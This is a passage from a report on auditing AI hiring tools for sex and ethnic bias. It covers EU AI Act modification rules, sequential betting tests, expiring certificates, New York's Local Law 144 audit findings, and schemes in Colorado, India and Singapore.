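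*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft. The table summarises his analysis.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for internal promotions, with new data, and adds video analysis | Likely, unless the first assessment covered it |
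| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | Unclear, because the purpose expands within the same listed use |
| Someone retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, though a planned retraining within set limits may be exempt |
| The retailer lowers the cut-off in the tool's settings | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code does not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Unclear, and depends on what the first assessment foresaw |

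Schnurr also lists changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model, as changes that can affect compliance, at least when they unlock new capabilities. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on fairness. For example, adding the five words "prefer candidates with uninterrupted careers" could prevent many women from getting interviews.

The provider can measure the effect by running the old and new versions on the same applications. Suppose that, among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 30 women lose an invitation under the new prompt and 10 gain one, while 8 men lose one and 12 gain one. The gap has grown by 2.4 points, with a standard error of only 0.8 points because pairing reduces chance variation, as in the name-swapping test. This comparison takes little enough work to run before every release. If the gap could now exceed the tolerance, the provider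 should repeat the full fairness test.

A new assessment can reuse some earlier test results. Schnurr points to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. He also notes that a provider can avoid later assessments by defining the initial one broadly. That is reasonable if the provider has tested the whole range of cut-offs and jobs it lists, but listing many "foreseen" changes without test results would be a loophole.

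An employer that makes a substantial modification legally becomes the tool's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor has to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out the change that made the system high-risk. But according to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the vendor about the modification. The vendor may then keep analysing the tool's data without knowing that the tool has changed since the vendor certified it.

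Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. As a safeguard, he suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. The feedback loop above shows why such reviews are worthwhile. Every comparison should include the certified version as well as the latest one, or the gap can grow unnoticed by 1.5 points at a time. The Commission is still preparing its guidelines on the subject, according to a document on IPEX, an information exchange between the EU's parliaments.

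### The trouble with checking every month

Monitoring normally presumes that a certified tool still complies, and raises an alarm if the data contradict this. Suppose the tool's true gap is exactly at the tolerance and the provider tests each month's new applications at the 5% level. False alarms accumulate just as they do when an auditor tests many groups. The chance of at least one in a year is

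1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

If a provider tests each month's data separately at the 5% significance level, the risk of at least one false alarm for a fair system is 84% over three years. If the provider instead adds each month's data to all the earlier data, the risk rises more slowly because the tests share data, but it still approaches 100% if the checks never end.

A Bonferroni correction for 12 monthly tests divides the significance level by 12. This would keep the risk of a false alarm to 5% over one year, but not longer, and the tests would miss more real breaches. With 500 women and 500 men a month and a true gap of 8 points, a monthly test detects the breach about 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only about 6% of the time at a twelfth of that level.

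False alarms waste a provider's time, and staff who have investigated several may stop taking alarms seriously or choose a test so insensitive that it never raises one. The provider therefore needs a test that keeps false alarms rare however often staff check the results.

### Betting against the tool

Chugg and colleagues proposed such a test in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023). An auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on the tool's decisions before seeing them. If the tool treats both groups alike, the auditor cannot expect to make money. If it treats them differently, a good betting strategy makes the money grow. The auditor reports a violation when the total exceeds 1/α, where α is the error rate, so the threshold is 20 for an error rate of 5%.

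This version tests for any gap at all. To test against a tolerance ε, the auditor can take one man's and one woman's application at a time and update the fortune K as follows:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Dₜ − ε)).

Here Dₜ is 1 if the tool invites only the man, −1 if it invites only the woman and 0 if it treats both the same. The stake, λₜ, sets how much of the fortune is at risk. With a stake of 0.25 and a tolerance of 5 points, the fortune grows by 23.75% when the tool invites only the man, shrinks by 26.25% when it invites only the woman and shrinks by 1.25% when it treats both the same.

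If the true gap is within the tolerance, Dₜ is on average no larger than ε, so no bet increases the auditor's expected fortune. Even if the auditor stops as soon as the fortune reaches 20, the expected fortune is still at most 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 therefore can't exceed 1 in 20, because a higher chance would make the expected fortune more than 20 × 1/20 = 1. The chance of a false alarm is thus at most 5%, whether the auditor looks once a year or after every pair of applications. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds even if the gap varies from month to month, as long as it never exceeds the tolerance and the auditor chooses every stake before seeing the result.

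The stake affects how quickly the auditor finds a real problem. If the tool invites 35% of men and 20% of women, a stake of 0.25 takes the fortune to 20 after about 240 pairs. If the tool invites 30% and 22%, that stake is too high and the auditor tends to lose money. A stake of about 0.08 works, but takes roughly 2,500 pairs. Since the auditor does not know the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues use Online Newton Step, a method that adjusts the stake after each result.

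This test detects large breaches quickly but can take years to detect a small one at a small employer. Its guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the tool complies. As written, the formula also detects only a disadvantage to women. To check both directions, an auditor can split the initial fortune between two sets of bets.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the betting approach to many streams of data at once, such as the decisions a tool makes for different employers. For a single stream, it reports that the expected time to an alarm grows at most in proportion to 1/Δ² × log(1/(αΔ²)), where Δ is the size of the violation. Halving the violation therefore makes this upper bound somewhat more than four times as large.

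Averaging the fortunes of separate auditors is a simple way to monitor several employers without pooling their applications, because the average of several fair games is also fair. With ten employers, one auditor's fortune has to reach about 200 to raise the alarm if the others have lost almost everything. At the employer with rates of 35% and 20%, that takes about 420 pairs instead of 240. An auditor can also split its fortune over time, holding some money back to start a new set of bets each month, so that losses from a long period of compliance do not delay the alarm when drift begins late.

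*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses betting to test whether a model's behaviour has changed. The auditor in effect bets that a test statistic will be higher than its expected value if nothing had changed, and gains when it is. A vendor could use this test after replacing the language model in its tool, though a change in behaviour is not necessarily a change in fairness.

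### A certificate with an expiry date

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, combines certification and monitoring in one scheme. He argues that a certificate should describe a failure rate for a stated mix of uses, at a stated level of confidence and until a stated date. It covers one exact version of the system, including its prompts, so any change ends its validity.

The company using the system declares its mix of uses. The overall failure rate is the sum of q × p over those uses, where q is each use's share and p is its failure rate. An assessor then draws a fresh sample and calculates an exact upper bound on the overall failure rate. After k failures in n trials, this bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α. If the limit is 5%, α is 2.5% and there are 400 trials, the system passes with at most 11 failures.

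Monitoring has its own error rate, β, which limits the chance of a false alarm about an acceptable system. The certification level limits the chance of a different error, approving an unacceptable system. A system just over the acceptable limit may go a long time without triggering an alarm, so the expiry date forces a new test. A fallback named in advance, such as human review, takes over when an alarm sounds, the certificate expires or someone changes the system.

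A company can cheat by declaring a mix of uses with too many easy cases. deVadoss simulated 500 situations with eight uses each. When the true failure rate was above the limit, companies that declared their mix honestly were certified 0.2% of the time, compared with 46% for companies that skewed it in their own favor. He proposes a penalty based on the squared differences between the declared mix and the uses observed later. A heavy enough penalty brought the rate of wrong certification back down to 0.2%. But his formula also charges honest companies, because it compares each case with the whole mix, and no single case can match a mix. At that penalty, an honest company would pay on average almost eight times what its certificate was worth. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the declared mix with the overall mix observed.

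deVadoss also simulated 24 rounds of certification, equivalent to two years of monthly retraining. Repeating a 5% test each round approved 94% of the acceptable versions, but approved at least one unacceptable version in 23% of runs. Halving the permitted error rate each round cut that 23% to 1%, but approved only 21% of the acceptable versions. α-investing, which restores some of the permitted error after each certificate, approved 92% of the acceptable versions and at least one unacceptable version in 34% of runs. deVadoss prefers it to plain repetition because it guarantees a low share of false certificates, though in this simulation plain repetition produced a slightly lower share.

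All the evidence comes from simulations, and the scheme is designed for failure rates, so it would need several changes before it could be used to certify fairness. A gap involves two rates, and combining a separate bound on each gives a looser limit than bounding the gap directly. For the 6,300 men and 6,300 women in the one-page record of the CV-screening tool, exact bounds at the 2.5% level put the men's rate at no more than 31.2% and the women's at no less than 25.9%. The gap could then be as large as 5.2 points, so the tool would fail the 5-point tolerance that it met in the equivalence test.

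The provider must also declare a separate mix for each group. Suppose a tool invites 40% of applicants for nursing posts and 20% for engineering posts, regardless of sex. If half the men and half the women apply for each, both groups have a selection rate of 30%. If the share of women applying for nursing posts then falls to 20%, women's selection rate drops to 24%, 6 points below men's. The overall mix alone would not reveal this gap.

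deVadoss leaves one problem open that matters for recruitment. If the system itself changes who applies, the penalty charges the company for a shift it did not declare but may have caused. A company whose tool discourages older people from applying arguably should pay, but one that attracts more women should not.

He criticises the AI Act for giving certificates no confidence level and no expiry date. Certificates from notified bodies do expire, after at most four or five years depending on the type of system. But the criticism about expiry still applies to the CV-screening tool, because its provider assesses it internally.

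### What should happen after an alarm?

The provider should first save an exact copy of the tool, its settings and its logs, because an engineer who hurries to correct a biased prompt could destroy evidence of the prompt's effects. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. The European Commission's draft guidance mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples to consider.

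Meanwhile, the employer needs another way to select applicants. If it has reason to think the tool puts fundamental rights at risk, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. Human review is the obvious fallback, but recruiters can discriminate too, so the employer should apply the same test to their decisions. Reading 10,000 CVs at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours, so an employer that hasn't planned a fallback has a strong reason to ignore the alarm.

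In one of deVadoss's simulations, the system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, and monitoring detected this after 55 cases on average. Switching to the fallback, handling cases by hand, cut failures by about four-fifths, but was worthwhile overall only if handling a case this way cost less than 19% of the harm from one failure. He therefore wants incident reports to include how many cases went to the fallback. Such calculations help with planning staff, but an employer cannot use the cost of human review to justify illegal discrimination.

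The provider then has to find the cause. It can check whether error rates, selection rates for each type of job or the mix of applicants have changed since certification, and it can run the certified version on recent applications. If an update caused the gap, returning to the earlier version may be enough. If the records were wrong, the provider should correct them and document why it dismissed the alarm. If the tool no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

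The employer should keep the recruitment campaign. Ending it would bring the gap back within the tolerance but would deny interviews to 56 qualified women. The provider should suspend the certificate for this group of applicants and look for a version of the tool that meets the tolerance for them. It should not simply raise the tolerance, though the regulator could reconsider whether overall selection rates are the right measure for such cases.

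Correcting a tool does not help the people it has already rejected. At the employer where the tool invited 35% of men and 20% of women, about 240 women had applied by the time of the alarm. If women had been invited at the same rate as men, 36 more of them would have received invitations. Recruiters should reread the rejected applications from that period, starting with those for jobs that are still open.

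## What happened where fairness audits were required or offered?

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 has been in force since 5 July 2023, long enough for researchers and a state auditor to examine the results. Colorado passed a broader law but replaced it before it took effect. India and Singapore offer voluntary assessments.

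### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must have the tool audited every year, post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the tool. The law defines the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

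A tool is covered only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gives an example in which recruiters choose ten applicants to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

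Two employers can therefore use the same CV-screening tool but have different duties. An employer that rejects everyone the tool marks "reject" needs an audit. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 30% and a written test 40% does not, even though the tool may be just as biased there.

The auditor calculates impact ratios for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The law does not require results for age or disability. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median applicant.

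The disparity in that rate can be much smaller than the disparity in hiring decisions. In the earlier example, where women score a quarter of a standard deviation lower than men on average, a cutoff that invited the top 10% of men gave an impact ratio of 0.63. But if equal numbers of men and women apply, about 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.82. The audit would report 0.82, even though 0.63 describes what happened to applicants.

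Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although it could still be sued for discrimination.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to CIO Dive, the summary must then justify the exclusion and still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor may exclude a group of 1,900, although that is enough people to estimate a 30% selection rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. Yet the auditor must report a ratio for a group of six if there are only 200 applicants.

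### Few audits, and many possible reasons

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for the required documents from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for the documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study recorded audits for 18 employers and notices to applicants for 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

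These figures show that 5% of employers visibly complied, not that the other 95% broke the law. Some may not use such software, or may use it in a way the law does not cover. Others may have posted an audit that the students did not find, which would not be surprising, since unsuccessful searches took them through an average of 19 web pages. But some employers may not have known about the law, and others may have hidden a bad result. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

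The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Doing so legally avoids the audit and protects applicants from a biased tool, but they may still face biased recruiters.

There is also some evidence of deliberate violations. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Wright and colleagues report that several of these auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. The interviews cannot show how common this was, and some auditors who had published audits refused to take part.

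Employers have a legal reason not to publish audits with low ratios. A low ratio doesn't violate Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant can use it in a discrimination case. Not publishing costs at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before their study began, but they could not establish why. Because the EEOC no longer investigates such disparities, the legal risk now comes mainly from private lawsuits and state agencies.

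Employers have so much discretion partly because of lobbying. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rules and found that civil society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep it, and the city did. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer uses it. The law would then apply even to employers that barely look at the score, but outsiders would find it much easier to tell who needs an audit.

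### Enforcement

DCWP has relied on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants rarely know whether a tool rejected them or whether the law covers that tool. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the reviewers made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached DCWP.

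DCWP checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

This is better evidence of non-compliance than the students' search, because both offices examined the same documents from employers that had accepted that the law applied to them. But the 17 violations are potential rather than proven, and they are not evidence about employers that had posted no audit.

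Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects DCWP to be more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission and now has more money and staff. The firm is describing the department's work in general, so it is unclear how much of this effort will go into enforcing the rules on hiring software.

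The audit itself has not changed. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including how they are hired. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois amendments in force since January 2026 instead prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of its use.

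### How much the published audits reveal

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. These organisations included only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

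In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the American four-fifths rule. All the low ratios were for ethnic groups or combinations of ethnicity and sex. Wright and colleagues had found only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) below 0.8, but the two results are closer than they seem because a complete audit has 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about 42% of complete audits will contain at least one.

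A low ratio is weak evidence of bias if nobody has tested whether it could be due to chance. The city's rules compare each group with whichever group has the highest rate, and they don't require a confidence interval. If a tool's true selection rate is 30% for all seven ethnic groups and 100 people from each apply, chance alone will typically put the highest measured rate near 36% and the lowest near 24%, a ratio of about 0.66. With 1,000 applicants per group, the typical lowest ratio is about 0.88. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues objected that analysts used to choose the protected group before looking at the data, whereas under these rules the data determine the reference group.

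A high ratio is not much more reliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Suppose the CV-screening tool invites 30% of women (120 of 400) and 35% of men, a ratio of 0.86, but another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate could be between 20% and 53%, and the ratio between 0.57 and 1.52. Among audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

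This worst case assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, which is still far too many for readers to take the published figures at face value.

About 75% of the audit reports used real applications and 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real applications. One auditor created the test scores with a random number generator. Random scores do not depend on anybody's sex or ethnicity, so in a large sample they will nearly always look fair, whether or not the tool is fair.

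Data from real applications can be uninformative too. The rules let several employers pool their data, and reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others seemed to contain the same results for tools made by HireVue. Readers usually could not tell how many of the applicants had applied to the employer that posted the report. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that employers are also allowed to leave out data from particular periods if they disclose this.

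The auditors had little control over these problems. The law places its duties on employers, but the software vendors often hold the data. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were reluctant to share it. One auditor said the city's guidance hardly mentioned sampling, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some clients concluded that their tools could not be biased because they had not recorded sex or ethnicity. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. The rules forbid guessing an applicant's group, but auditors said the practice continued.

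Auditors also disagreed about what independence means. The city's rules, reproduced in *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. Yet some interviewees said employers had conducted early audits in-house because they considered another department independent enough, which is hard to reconcile with the rules. Others saw no conflict of interest in advising the clients they audited.

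Only 11 auditors appear in the reports, and three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. One auditor gave "pass" verdicts even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it provided for annual impact assessments. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

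Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it requires transparency and documentation and gives the people affected certain rights. It drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and also drops the annual assessments. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a company can meet the new law's main duties without comparing how its tool treats women and men.

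The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The attorney general must also write the detailed disclosure rules by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

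Colorado therefore offers no evidence on whether a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination works, though it does show that such duties can be fragile. The state's insurance regulator had likewise proposed numerical limits for life insurers and never adopted them.

### Voluntary schemes in India and Singapore

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems in 2023. An assessor examines the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen measures, and then tests the system. The results are a bias index for each protected characteristic and an overall fairness score. A provider can assess its own system or hire an independent auditor.

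Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, list the standard as one of the few that set out an assessment procedure, and note that it includes certification. Agarwal works for the government department that oversees the centre. The standard could also be used for software that doesn't judge people directly. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) warns that biased software in future 6G phone networks could give users worse service because of where they live or what brand of equipment they use.

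A single score makes it easy to compare products but can hide a serious problem. Suppose one tool has a gap of 4 points on each of sex, age, ethnicity and disability, while another has a gap of 16 points on ethnicity and none on the others. A simple average would rate them equally. A formula that gives large gaps more weight would rate the second tool lower, but buyers would still need the separate results to learn which group it disadvantages. There seems to be no public list of systems certified under the Indian standard, so its effect on providers is unknown.

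Singapore's government launched AI Verify as a pilot in 2022 and released it as open-source software a year later. It combines questions about a company's procedures with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. For the fairness tests, the company supplies its model and labelled test data and chooses the groups to compare. The software calculates measures such as each group's false positive and false negative rates. AI Verify does not set a pass mark or certify that a system is free of bias.

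A report on error rates alone would show no gap for the earlier tool that invited 45 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. AI Verify's main advantage is that a company can run it on its own computers without showing anyone its model, but outsiders then have to trust the company's choice of data.

### The schemes compared

| | New York | India | Singapore | Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Impact ratio | Chosen measures, combined into a score | Chosen by the company, often error rates | None set |
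| Tolerance | None | Set during the assessment | None set | None |
| Test of uncertainty | None required | Not one of the three steps | None required | None |
| Assessor | Independent auditor | Provider or independent auditor | Usually the company itself | No assessment required |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Voluntary | Voluntary | Disclosures to people affected, but no fairness results |

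New York requires audit results to be published but sets no limit on acceptable disparity, while India's standard sets thresholds but does not require publication. The draft European bias standard is closer to India's, since the provider sets the acceptable limit and the results stay in a confidential file.

Wright and colleagues suggest that a better version of New York's law could set a minimum impact ratio. Employers would then at least know which results were acceptable, and a tool with a ratio of 0.4 could not stay in use. But applying a minimum of 0.8 to the current calculations would often produce the wrong result. A fair tool tested on 100 people from each of seven groups would usually fail by chance, and a tool that invites women at 63% of the men's rate could pass because the ratio of its scoring rates is 0.82. Before setting a minimum, the city would have to require auditors to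 measure selection at the cut-off the employer actually uses and to report how uncertain the result is.

Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit their audits to a central public archive in a standard format and keep old ones available, because some employers replaced an audit with a new one at the same web address. An archive would make it much easier to notice when an audit disappears. It would not solve null compliance, because an employer could still decide that the law did not apply to its tool.

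### Did hiring become fairer?

None of these studies can answer that question, because none compares how applicants fared under the law with how similar applicants fared without it. The studies count documents, examine the figures in them or report what auditors experienced.

Even a clear improvement in the published ratios would be hard to interpret. If the average ratio rose from 0.80 to 0.90 in two years, vendors might have improved their tools, or employers with low ratios might have stopped publishing. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. An employer whose report had no follow-up may have broken the law or stopped using the tool. If it stopped using the tool, no audit shows whether its recruiters' decisions are fairer.

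A better study would compare the same employers' decisions for jobs inside and outside New York, before and after July 2023. It would have to include decisions made without software, and employers would have to share records that many have kept private. Researchers could do without those records by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They can no longer do this for the period before the law, but as DCWP tightens enforcement, it could choose at random which employers to review first. Researchers could then compare how the matched applicants fare at those employers and at the ones still waiting for a review.
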